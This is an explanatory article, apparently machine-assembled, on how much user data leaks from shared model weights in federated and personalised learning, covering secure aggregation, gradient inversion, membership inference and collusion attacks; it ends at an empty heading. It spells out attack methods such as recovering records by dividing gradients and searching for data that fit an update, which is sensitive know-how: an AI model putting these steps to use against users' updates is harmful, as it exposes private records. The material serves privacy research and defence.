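# Privacy leakage from sharing trained model weights between users

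## What federated and personalised learning share between users

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many different people or organisations. Each of them trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed copy to a central computer, which combines the copies and sends the result out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train on the data on people's phones, including photos and everything the owner types, even passwords and messages, without storing them centrally. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google now trains next-word prediction and emoji suggestions for its Gboard keyboard this way. Apple and Meta run their own systems. Other projects join a handful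 of institutions, such as hospitals that cannot pool their scans.

A participant (most papers write "client") is a user, device or institution that trains on its own data and receives the shared model. The server collects the participants' results, combines them and sends back the shared model. Personalised learning adds a model, or part of a model, fitted to each user. All these schemes share weights instead of data, but the weights are derived from the data. Researchers disagree about how much of one user's behaviour the weights expose, and to whom.

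### Weights, gradients and small steps

A model of this kind consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for turning an input into a prediction. The smallest possible model has one weight, $w$, and predicts $w \times x$. Suppose $x$ is the number of hours someone uses a phone and the model predicts $y$, the number of messages they send. With $w = 2$, it predicts two messages for one hour of use. If the person sent five, a larger $w$ would have given a closer prediction.

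A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and for this loss it equals $(wx - y)\,x$. With $w = 2$, $x = 1$ and $y = 5$, the gradient is $(2 - 5) \times 1 = -3$. The minus sign means that raising $w$ lowers the loss. Training therefore multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 2 to 2.3, and the next example moves it again.

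A real model's gradient has one entry for every weight. According to Daly and colleagues, the systems that train on phones can reliably handle models with millions of weights, so a gradient can contain millions of numbers, all computed from the user's data. Even in the toy case, anyone who knows that $w$ was 2 and the gradient was −3 can work out that $(2x - y)\,x = -3$. This one equation is not enough to determine both $x$ and $y$, but a model with more weights gives more equations.

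### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging, the procedure that McMahan and colleagues proposed, is still the most widely used way of combining participants' work, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) in their survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey that grew out of a workshop at Google, breaks a round into five steps:

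1. The server picks some participants. On phones, it usually considers only devices that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each of them downloads the current shared weights and a training program.
3. Each trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects and combines the results, and may drop devices that are too slow.
5. The server updates the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

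For phones, the survey gives typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

The combining step is a weighted average. If participant $k$ holds $n_k$ records, the participants together hold $n$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ is participant $k$'s weight after training in round $t$, the new shared weight is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

In the simplest version each participant takes one training step, so that $w^k_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_k$ the average gradient on that participant's data. Take three users of the message model, with $w_t = 2$, $\eta = 0.1$, and every record covering one hour of use:

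| User | Records | Messages per hour | Average gradient | Weight after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 | −2 | 2.2 |
| Chloe | 20 | 5 | −3 | 2.3 |

Chloe holds half the records, so her weight counts twice as much as each of the others. The server computes $0.25 \times 1.9 + 0.25 \times 2.2 + 0.5 \times 2.3 = 2.175$ and sends 2.175 to everyone.

Participants take many training steps before sending an update, because phones compute quickly and upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues found that extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They also found that averaging depends on a common starting point. They trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each model on its own 600 images. The average of the two models was bad when they started from different random weights, but did better on the full training set than either model alone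 when they started from the same weights. The server therefore has to send out the current shared model at the start of each round, which is why participants get to see it.

### What a participant can work out by subtraction

Put the one-step rule into the averaging formula and the old shared weight comes out of the sum:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k.$$

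The right-hand side is the average gradient over everybody's data in that round. The left-hand side can be computed from only two successive shared models and the learning rate. Ana receives 2, then 2.175, and computes $(2 - 2.175)/0.1 = -1.75$. If she also knows that she supplied a quarter of the records, she can subtract her own contribution, $0.25 \times 1$, to get −2. Dividing by the remaining three quarters gives about −2.67, the average gradient over Ben and Chloe's data. In a group of two, the same calculation would give her the other person's gradient exactly.

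Wilson, Yue and colleagues (2024) build on this subtraction in *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data*. They subtract the old model from the new one, which only flips the sign, and assume that all participants use the same learning rate in a round. When participants take several local steps, the difference contains the sum of each person's gradients over those steps. This is harder to interpret than a single gradient per person because the weights change with every step.

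To isolate one round's change by subtraction, a participant must also receive the shared model in successive rounds. Someone who sees it only in rounds 10 and 50 gets the combined change of forty rounds. If a server picks 1,000 phones at random from ten million for each round, a given phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking part in a round and a 1 in 100 million chance of taking part in two particular successive rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that a phone will probably join a given training task only once. When institutions train a model together, there are typically between 2 and 100 of them, and each may take part in every round and so collect the whole series of shared models. Wilson and colleagues consider this second case, using the example of a group of hospitals training a classifier for rare diseases.

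### What personalised learning shares

When users differ, one shared model fits none of them perfectly. Ana sends one message an hour and Chloe sends five, so a shared estimate of 2.175 is wrong for both. Personalised methods therefore let part of the model differ between users, and they vary in which part stays on the user's device.

The most common split is between the body of a network, the early layers that turn raw input into useful features, and its last layer or layers, often called the head, which turn those features into a prediction. In *Neural Federated Learning for Livestock Growth Prediction* (2026), each farm trains the whole network, but the server averages and sends out only the body. The head, which reflects the farm's own growth patterns and management, never leaves the farm. *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation*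 (2026) describes a related method, Ditto, in which every participant trains two full models side by side, one shared and one personal, with a penalty that keeps the personal model close to the shared one.

Sending a large pre-trained model every round uses a lot of bandwidth, so users can instead share an adapter, a small set of extra weights that each user trains on top of a fixed base model. In the most popular type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a large weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and the model uses $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ in its place, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their shared narrow dimension and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and $r = 8$, the adapter has 16,000 weights, compared with one million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first, and any change it later makes to the model comes from its training data.

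Designers disagree about whether to share the adapter. Yi, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FedLAFP*, give each participant two adapters. The server averages one, the other stays private, and the model mixes them in proportions that each participant also keeps private. With twelve simulated participants and four image-recognition tests, the method's average accuracy was 86.93%, 1.30 percentage points above the best competing method. Keeping one adapter private therefore need not reduce accuracy here, but they did not measure leakage, and the shared adapter still trains on each participant's data. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) instead proposes sharing the base model and keeping all adapters private. Its training data are users' preferences between a language model's answers, and the stated reason for the design is that adapters trained on such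 data can encode a person's behaviour and style.

If the base model stays frozen and every adapter is kept private, users cannot learn from each other. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as a drawback of giving each user a separate adapter, along with the storage and computation that all the adapters require. *Personalized Pieces* (2024) instead splits existing users' adapters into pieces, one per layer, and puts them in a shared pool. The system then assembles an adapter for a new user from the pieces that best match that user's history. Parts of one person's adapter are therefore used in another person's model, without any averaging to obscure them.

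In decentralised learning, participants train their own models and send them directly to one another, without a server. In gossip learning, as *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) defines it, each participant periodically sends its model to randomly chosen others and need not wait for the rest. How many people see a given model depends on who is connected to whom. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), which applies gossip learning to images of tissue, compares three networks of six participants, in which each participant sends its model to two, three or all five of the others. Each recipient gets the sender's current model, which has just been trained on that sender's data but also carries traces of the models mixed in earlier.

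### Who sees what

The table lists what each party receives during normal training. An outsider is anyone who obtains the finished model, for example by installing an app that contains it.

| Arrangement | Server | Other participants | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Every participant's model update | The shared model, in each round they join | The final shared model |
| Shared body, private last layer | Updates to the body | The shared body | The body, which makes no predictions without a last layer |
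| One shared and one private adapter | Updates to the shared adapter | The averaged adapter | The base model and the averaged adapter |
| Shared base model, private adapters | Updates to the base model | The shared base model | The final base model |
| Pool of adapter pieces | Whoever runs the pool sees all pieces | Pieces of other users' adapters, if they run the model themselves | Nothing, unless someone publishes the pool |
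| Whole models sent to peers | No server | Each neighbour's full model | Nothing, unless a participant publishes a model |

A model update is the change in a model's weights after training on one participant's data. It is the most revealing item in the first row. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, hides individual updates from the server but doesn't change the other two columns. Outsiders differ in how much access they have to a model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a final model may be on hundreds of millions of devices. Someone who has partly compromised a device can query the model and read its answers (black-box access), while someone with full control of the device can read the weights (white-box access).

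An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but keeps every message it receives and tries to learn what it can from them. A malicious party may break the rules in any way that helps it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning among institutions, takes both definitions from standard cryptography. Ana's subtraction is an honest-but-curious attack. She uses only numbers that the server sent her, so nobody else can notice it. A malicious participant could send in a distorted update designed to make other people's later contributions easier to read. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) lists attacks of both kinds on the series of shared models.

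### What "behaviour" means here

The data are mostly records of what people do, and typing is the clearest example. McMahan and colleagues raised the privacy risk of typing data in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning. In a bag-of-words language model, which has one input per dictionary word, each weight's gradient is a multiple of its input, as in the toy formula $(wx - y)\,x$. A word the user never typed has an input of zero and therefore a gradient of zero, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the user typed. After averaging, those entries still show which words someone in the round typed, but not who typed them. McMahan and colleagues expected denser networks to be harder to attack, but did not rule out attacks on them.

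Users' choices are a second kind of personal information in the training data. A recommender system trains on the films, posts or products that a person liked, and an adapter for a language model may train on which answers a person preferred. Over time, such records reveal habits, including the places someone visits. Bourgerie and colleagues note that an observer of successive shared models can tell when examples with a certain property first enter the training data.

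A user's membership of a group can matter more than any single record. *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary who lists items, such as political videos or health-related places, and looks for the users whose models fit the list best. The adversary can learn that someone probably belongs to a group, such as protesters or people with a certain illness, without recovering any particular video or visit.

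Leakage here means whatever a recipient can learn about a user, Ana, because her data was used in training. A keyboard model that has learned that "birthday" often follows "happy" reveals nothing about her, because that is a general pattern. Differential privacy quantifies the difference her data can make by setting a mathematical limit on any one person's influence.

### What evaluation requires

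Anyone who releases a shared model has to test it by counting its mistakes on examples with known answers, so the model and the examples must be in the same place. This is awkward in federated learning, which is designed to keep the best examples with the users who hold them.

In federated evaluation, the server sends the model to devices held out of training, each device tests it on local data, and the server receives only combined scores. This suits typed text, since the next word a person types is the right answer, but every testing device receives the weights. The server can instead test the model itself, on a public proxy dataset or on data from users who opted in. McMahan and colleagues warned early on about proxy data, because people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia, and the photos on their phones differ from those on Flickr. A third option is to move both the model and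 the data into a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs approved code on encrypted data that the machine's operator cannot read.

Personal models are even harder to test. The shared body can't make predictions without a last layer, so measuring how well the system works for Ana requires both her private layer and her data, and normally only her own device has both. Yi and colleagues ran a simulation in which they held all the models and data, which nobody does in a real deployment, so they could divide the test images among the twelve participants in the same skewed proportions as the training images.

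A tester often needs very little information. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an ideal case in which an analyst only has to decide whether a model's quality is above some threshold before its release. The analyst would receive only that yes or no, without access to the training data or the weights.

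## The case that averaged weights are safe to share

The case for sharing averaged weights starts with how little data federated learning collects. Ana's messages and photos stay on her phone, and the server can delete her model update once it has added it to a sum. The result is an average of updates from hundreds or thousands of people, including Ana. A central database would instead hold everyone's actual records for as long as its owner chose to keep them, and a thief could steal them or a court could order their release.

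However, Ana has to trust that the deletion happens. Defenders of weight sharing therefore rely on secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing her individual update. For example, *FPLIER* (2026), a federated version of the Pathway-Level Information Extractor method, combines secure aggregation with experiments to find settings that "appear sufficiently safe in practice".

### How secure aggregation works

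Let Ana, Ben and Chloe be users 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that their updates are the single numbers 4, 7 and 1.

1. Each pair of users agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Ana and Ben agree on 10, Ana and Chloe on −3, and Ben and Chloe on 5. The server knows none of these.
2. In each pair, the user with the lower number adds the mask to their update and the other user subtracts it.
3. Each user sends only the masked result.
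4. The server adds up what it receives.

| User | Update | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1) | 4 | 4 + 10 + (−3) | 11 |
| Ben (2) | 7 | 7 − 10 + 5 | 2 |
| Chloe (3) | 1 | 1 − (−3) − 5 | −1 |
| Sum | 12 | | 12 |

Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the true sum, 12. It cannot recover the three updates from the three messages, because updates of 0, 0 and 12 with masks of 0, 11 and 2 would have produced the same messages. In a real system, the users do this for every weight in the model. They first round their updates to whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so the server cannot infer anything about an update from the size of its masked number.

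If Chloe's phone loses its connection after she has agreed her masks, the server has 11 + 2 = 13, but Ana's and Ben's updates add up to 11. The users therefore give each other shares of the secrets behind their masks in advance, so that enough users together can help the server remove the leftover 2. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that the need for phones to stay online through several exchanges has limited its use. The paper's new protocol needs one message from each phone and adds random noise to the sum before the server can read it. Google will use it to collect statistics on how well models on phones work, rather than to train them.

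Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) state in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* that the masked messages carry no information about anyone's update beyond the sum. This holds even if the server colludes with some of the users, up to half of them in most protocols. But colluders can still subtract their own updates from the sum. If Ben tells the server that his update was 7, the server learns that Ana's and Chloe's add up to 5. If Chloe also reveals hers, the server learns Ana's exactly.

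### How far an average dilutes one person

The guarantee covers the messages and leaves open what the sum reveals about Ana. Elkordy and colleagues tried to answer this with mutual information, a measure of how much uncertainty about one thing disappears on seeing another. They considered the simplest kind of training, in which each participant takes one step on a batch of records, and an honest-but-curious server. For one round, they proved that the information the sum gives about one participant's update is at most

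$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of participants, $B$ is the number of records in each participant's batch, $C$ is a constant, and $d^*$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which gradients vary from one record to another. Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/N$ once $N$ is large, which is the dilution argument in mathematical form. The logarithm, for example, is 0.69 for two participants, 0.051 for twenty and 0.001 for a thousand.

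They also estimated the leakage by experiment, using a small image-recognition network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photos. The leakage fell below 5% of the information in a batch once there were 20 participants. It fell further with larger batches but rose with more training rounds.

The theorem assumes that everyone's records come from the same distribution, which leaves out people with unusual habits, whom an average hides least. The size of $d^*$ also matters, because with a thousand participants and $d^* = 10{,}000$, the second term alone allows about seven bits of leakage. That is far less than a photo contains, but revealing whether a particular record was in Ana's data takes only one bit. Five per cent of a batch of photos is also far more than one bit. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) also objects that mutual information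 measures average leakage and gives no guarantee for the worst case, so a few people could lose a great deal of privacy even when the average is low.

### Attacks under realistic training conditions

Defenders also point out that attacks do badly outside the laboratory. These are mostly gradient inversion attacks, in which the server adjusts made-up data until the data produce the update it received. Attack papers often assume that the victim puts all its records into one batch, takes one training step and sends the exact gradient. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, by Du, Hu and colleagues, drops these assumptions one at a time for an honest-but-curious server that tries to recover images from one participant's update.

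Extra training steps weakened the attacks most. Du and colleagues tested two strong attacks on four CIFAR-10 images. One searches directly for images that fit the update, and the other searches among the outputs of a pre-trained image generator. They scored each reconstruction by how different it looked from the original, with 0 for identical images, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

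| Training steps before sending | Direct search | Search with a generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

Each further step mixes another gradient into the update, and a participant with thousands of records takes far more than eight steps.

The attacks also worked only on small images, below 64 by 64 pixels, in batches of fewer than 30. This is partly because, as in the toy model, different batches can produce the same gradient when a batch has more pixels than the network has weights. Reconstructions of clocks showed the outline but not the time. Across nine networks trained for 100 rounds, the attacks succeeded only in the early rounds, and against VGG-11 they stopped working after about fifteen. In one test with 100 participants, rounding each number in the update to two bits defeated the attacks and lowered accuracy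 by no more than five percentage points.

But one of their results shows that sharing only part of a model is not a protection in itself. The attack recovered images better from the gradient of a single block of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, than from the whole gradient, because the smaller search was easier. That block held 2.27% of the network's weights.

In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) ran nine published attacks in simulated federated training, eight by the server and one by a participant. In the basic setting, 100 participants each held about 500 images and trained in batches of ten. Most of the server's attacks produced unrecognisable pictures. The best of the ordinary gradient-inversion methods gave vaguely recognisable images, but only blocks of colour when each participant had ten times as much data. Another attack's seemingly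 good pictures came largely from the generator it had been given, and the attack failed when they used an untrained generator instead.

Zhu and colleagues state in their abstract that none of the attacks works effectively in realistic settings, but their experiments contain exceptions. The Robbing the Fed attack recovered clear images even with larger batches and more training, but it requires the server to insert an extra block in front of the network, and the shared model failed to learn with that block in place. Another attack recovered good images from a simple network when 1,000 participants held about 50 images each. Zhu and colleagues expect few builders to choose that network, which reached 51% accuracy against 86% for a better one. Still, the result shows that people who contribute little data are easier targets, and many phone users contribute little.

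Newer work has weakened part of this evidence. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used methods from error-correcting codes to solve for the images directly instead of searching for them. Merely by observing honest training, their attack recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 full-sized ImageNet photos. The limits that Du and colleagues found on image and batch size therefore no longer hold for single-step training, the only kind this attack covers. In that kind of training, the average is also the gradient of one large batch, so eight users with 16 images each would give the server much the same thing as one user with 128. Secure aggregation might then hide who owned each image without hiding the images. The best remaining argument for safety here is that participants usually take many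 steps before sharing their weights.

A malicious server can do more, since it can send out a model built to extract data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that participants can catch it. They sort the known attacks by how visible they are:

- **Extra layers.** Common software refuses or ignores weights for layers that the participant's own copy of the model lacks.
- **Hand-set weights.** Filters that pass an image through unchanged stand out on inspection.
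- **Trained manipulation.** An attack called SEER learns its changes by ordinary training, so they look natural, and it can pull one image out of a batch of 512. It depends on batch normalisation, an older technique that ties the images in a batch together, and it loses force after a few local steps.

The first of these checks assumes that the participant has an independent copy of the model's design. Phones download the training program along with the weights, so a party other than the server would have to verify the program.

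Wang and Li also built a detector that a participant runs before the real training starts. It runs five training steps on 128 of the participant's own records and looks for abnormal jumps in the weights of a few vulnerable layers. The largest jump score stayed below 4,000 for an honest model and reached almost 100 billion under attack. The check took less than a second, though on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Wang and Li claim that the detector works against every known attack, but their table of results covers only one, which a simpler test already caught. *ARES* (2026) has since introduced a malicious-server attack that handles large batches without changing the model's architecture, so a participant would have to find it in the weights. Wang and Li's tests predate this attack.

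Nearly all of this evidence concerns attacks by the server. Du and colleagues and Wang and Li did not test attacks by other participants. Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks, only one of which was by another participant. That attack produced recognisable handwritten digits but failed on colour photos.

### What the sum still reveals

The main criticism of this view is that hiding each update does not protect the sum. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a server that has two candidate updates for Ana, for instance from training on two different sets of records. The server sees only the sum for a single round and must decide which of the two she sent. Everyone else's updates act as noise, and the question is whether that noise hides hers well enough.

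In each round, 60, 70 or 90 of 100 participants trained a very small network on either a table of 30,162 personal records or images of handwritten digits. On the personal records, the server's error rates could be as low as 0.005 in both directions, meaning it mistook each candidate for the other about once in 200 trials. By the standard the paper cites, error rates of 0.07 would already mean no privacy. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 barely reduced the leakage. The digit model, with 7,850 weights instead of 210, leaked more.

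The number of weights explains the result. Suppose the two candidates differ by 1 in every weight, and the other participants add noise with a typical size of 10. A single weight tells the server almost nothing. But over 10,000 weights the small clues add up faster than the noise does, and if the noise is independent from weight to weight, the two cases end up ten standard deviations apart. Ngo and colleagues calculate that for $d$ weights and $n$ other participants the separation between the two most different updates is at least

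$$2\sqrt{d/n}.$$

For a million weights and a thousand other participants, this comes to 63 standard deviations. Reducing it to 1 would take four million participants in the same round. Dilution therefore fails for a whole model, though it seems convincing for one number. Splitting the model into pieces and adding them up separately does not help, because the leaks from the pieces accumulate.

Some of Ngo and colleagues' assumptions favour the attacker. The server can simulate typical participants, and it used 25,000 simulated updates to learn what the noise looks like. They then picked the pair of candidates that was easiest to tell apart, out of 5,000 simulated updates for the personal records and 1,000 for the digits. They also left out the rounding used in real protocols, which adds a little protection. Other assumptions favour privacy, because the participants' data were independent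 of each other and the server saw only the first round. With this attack, the server can recognise data it already suspects but cannot reconstruct unknown data. A defender of averaging can fairly call this a much smaller harm than a stolen photo, but it is serious where taking part is itself the secret, as with a model trained only on patients with a certain disease.

The server can learn more from many rounds than from one. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a passive observer who uses the sums from many rounds to infer facts about individual participants. The attack relies on different people taking part in each round. If Ana, Ben and Chloe's updates add up to 12 in one round and Ben and Chloe's add up to 8 in the next, Ana's was probably near 4. Updates change between rounds, so the observer has to combine many such comparisons.

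A malicious server can bypass secure aggregation in one round. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) presents two attacks that work however many people take part, even against a perfect version of the protocol. The server sends different models to different users. If it designs Ben's and Chloe's models so that their updates are zero, the sum is Ana's update alone. The protocol still computes the sum correctly and reveals nothing else, but the sum no longer hides Ana's update. Ben and Chloe could detect the attack by comparing their models with Ana's, if they had a way to do so.

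### Secure aggregation without a server

In decentralised learning, each participant can use secure aggregation to receive a weighted sum of its neighbours' models without seeing any individual model. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) show how a group of honest-but-curious participants can defeat this protection by pooling their sums. In the simplest case, a colluder has only one honest neighbour, so the group can subtract its own models from that colluder's sum to recover the honest neighbour's model.

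With two or more honest neighbours, colluders cannot work out an individual model from one sum, but they sometimes can from several. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold a number, and three colluders receive the sums Ana + Ben = 11, Ben + Chloe = 8 and Ana + Chloe = 5. These add up to 24, which counts each number twice, so the total is 12. Subtracting Ben and Chloe's 8 leaves Ana's number, 4. Real colluders have a harder problem because secure aggregation hides the weight each neighbour has in a sum, and sometimes which neighbours are in it, so they have to find the mixing weights as well as the models.

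Yu and colleagues recognised this as a version of the hidden subset sum problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades. The same hidden mixing weights apply to every weight in the model, so each model weight supplies another set of sums. After scaling, the mixing weights are small whole numbers, which lets the colluders find them with lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that find unusually short vectors in a grid of points. The colluders then solve linear equations to recover the honest participants' models. In tests on images, tables and text, the attack recovered the original updates, which were then used to reconstruct training data.

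The attack needs several conditions:

- **Enough colluders.** In the part of the network under attack, there must be at least as many colluders as honest participants whose models they want to recover.
- **Different views.** If everyone is connected to everyone with equal weights, all the colluders receive the same average and pooling adds nothing. Sparse networks give them different sums.
- **Exact sums.** The protocol must reveal the sums without added noise, although the method allows for small rounding errors.
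- **A shared start.** The colluders can calculate an honest participant's exact update only in the first round, when everyone begins with the same known weights. Later they recover the participant's current model, but not the change that the latest training made to it.

An honest participant with no colluding neighbours is safe for that round, since its model has not yet reached the group.

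## The case that weights should be treated as personal data

People who want to treat weights as personal data point out that a user's phone calculates its model update from that user's records alone. A zipped photo looks like meaningless characters, but it is still a copy of the photo because software can restore it. Training also converts the user's records into another format, and the server that receives the update may be able to recover them. If it can, sending the update amounts to sending the records.

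EU law supports part of this argument, because it defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU countries, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form only a machine can read. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can recover the data from the weights, and with how much effort. For a single record and a simple model, one division is enough to recover the record.

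### Recovering a record by division

The toy message model has one weight, and its gradient of −3 gives an attacker one equation with two unknowns, the hours $x$ and the messages $y$. Most real models also have biases, which are numbers they add to a result whatever the input is. With a bias $b$, the toy model predicts $wx + b$, and the gradient for the bias is the error, $wx + b - y$. If $w = 2$ and $b = 0$, a record of one hour and five messages gives a gradient of −3 for both the weight and the bias. The attacker can recover the whole record by dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's to get $x = 1$, then using the error of −3 to get $y = 5$.

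The same division works on a linear layer, a standard building block of neural networks. Each neuron in the layer multiplies every input by a weight, sums the products and adds a bias. Its error signal $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes as that sum rises. The gradient for each weight is $\delta$ times the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is $\delta$ itself. Take the input $(2, 5)$ and an error signal of 0.3:

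$$\text{weight gradient} = 0.3 \times (2, 5) = (0.6,\ 1.5), \qquad \text{bias gradient} = 0.3, \qquad \frac{(0.6,\ 1.5)}{0.3} = (2, 5).$$

The server receives both gradients in the update, so it needs no outside knowledge. The division fails only when the error signal is zero. For example, the common ReLU neuron outputs zero and passes back no gradient for a record whenever its sum for that record is negative.

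Batches make recovery harder. Add a second record, $(4, 1)$, with an error signal of 0.1. Its gradients are $(0.4, 0.1)$ and 0.1, but the update contains only the totals, $(1.0, 1.6)$ and 0.4. The ratio is now $(2.5, 4.0)$, which is nobody's record. It consists of three quarters of the first record and one quarter of the second, in proportion to their error signals, and endless other pairs of records would give the same answer. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write the general rule for a neuron as

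$$\frac{\text{weight gradient}}{\text{bias gradient}} = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\delta_j}{\sum_k \delta_k},$$

where the sums run over the records to which the neuron responds.

However, a layer has many neurons, and they respond to different records. Suppose a second neuron has the same error signals but responds only to $(2, 5)$. Subtracting its gradients from the first neuron's totals leaves a weight gradient of $(0.4, 0.1)$ and a bias gradient of 0.1. Dividing the first by the second gives the other record, $(4, 1)$. An attacker who can find or create enough such pairs of neurons can separate all the records in a batch. This recovers the input to that particular layer, so if the network starts with other kinds of layer, the attacker gets intermediate features instead of the original photo.

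### Which words an update reveals

A language model begins by looking up each word in its embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every word or word fragment (token) in its vocabulary. If Ana types "meet me at the clinic", the model looks up five rows. No other row affects the loss, so, as in the bag-of-words model, the server can tell from the non-zero gradients that she typed "clinic", though not the order of the words. Extra local training does not hide the words either, because under plain gradient training the row of a word that never occurs in her data does not change, however many steps she takes. A recommender system with one row per film leaks in the same way.

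Some language models reuse the embedding table to produce their output. Training then changes every row a little, because it lowers the scores of wrong answers, so the server has to compare the direction and size of the changes rather than just check which rows changed.

The output layer reveals the correct answers in a similar way. Training raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the scores of the others, so the bias gradient for an answer can be negative only if that answer occurred in the batch. In a keyboard model, the correct answers are the words the person typed next. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested this on a network that sorts sketches into ten classes, with participants training only the last layer. From one participant's single training step on five sketches, the server recovered the complete list of their classes, although this required careful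 tuning of one setting in the attack.

### Searching for data that fit the update

When division gives only a mixture, an attacker can search for the data instead. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced this approach in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). It has four steps:

1. The server makes up some data, such as an image of random noise and a guessed label.
2. It calculates the gradient that the made-up data would produce in the model it sent to Ana.
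3. It measures the distance between this gradient and the one it received from her.
4. It adjusts the made-up data to shrink the distance, and returns to step 2.

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and changes the weights, whereas this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the data. Most later versions minimise

$$D\big(g(x),\, g^*\big) + \lambda\, \omega(x),$$

where $g^*$ is the gradient the server received, $g(x)$ is the gradient of the made-up data $x$, and $D$ is the distance between them. The term $\omega(x)$ penalises data that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty helps to choose among the many inputs that produce nearly the same gradient. The 2019 attack had no such term and, according to Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, worked only on networks with random starting weights. A penalty on differences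 between neighbouring pixels later made attacks on trained networks possible, but it also blurred the images.

Baglin and colleagues replace most of that smoothing with a flow-matching model, a type of image generator. For any image, the generator calculates how much to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the image more realistic. Noise needs much larger changes than a natural photo, so the total change can serve as the penalty.

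Federated averaging complicates the attack because the server receives the sum of many steps rather than one gradient. The attack assumes that some model between the starting and final weights has a gradient pointing in nearly the same direction as the total weight change. It searches for that model and the images together.

In their main test, an honest-but-curious server attacked participants who had trained a small image-recognition network on five batches before sending their weights. The scores measure structural similarity to the original images, with 1 for a perfect match:

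| Attack | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GradInversion (2021) | 0.159 | 0.077 |
| Surrogate Model Extension (2023) | 0.560 | 0.423 |
| Flow matching (2026) | 0.621 | 0.444 |

These scores come from the second epoch of training, when the network had learned little. Baglin and colleagues used batches of eight in their test across epochs but give no batch size for the scores in the table. The attack took 20,000 to 30,000 search steps on a single gaming graphics card. Baglin and colleagues trained the generator on ImageNet and argue that an attacker therefore needs no data resembling the victim's. The CIFAR-10 results support this better than the Tiny-ImageNet results, because Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

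Adding random noise to the updates reduced the leakage but made the model much less accurate. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered the CIFAR-10 similarity from 0.621 to 0.469 and the model's accuracy from 70.32% to 59.77%. Doubling the noise reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Reconstructing text

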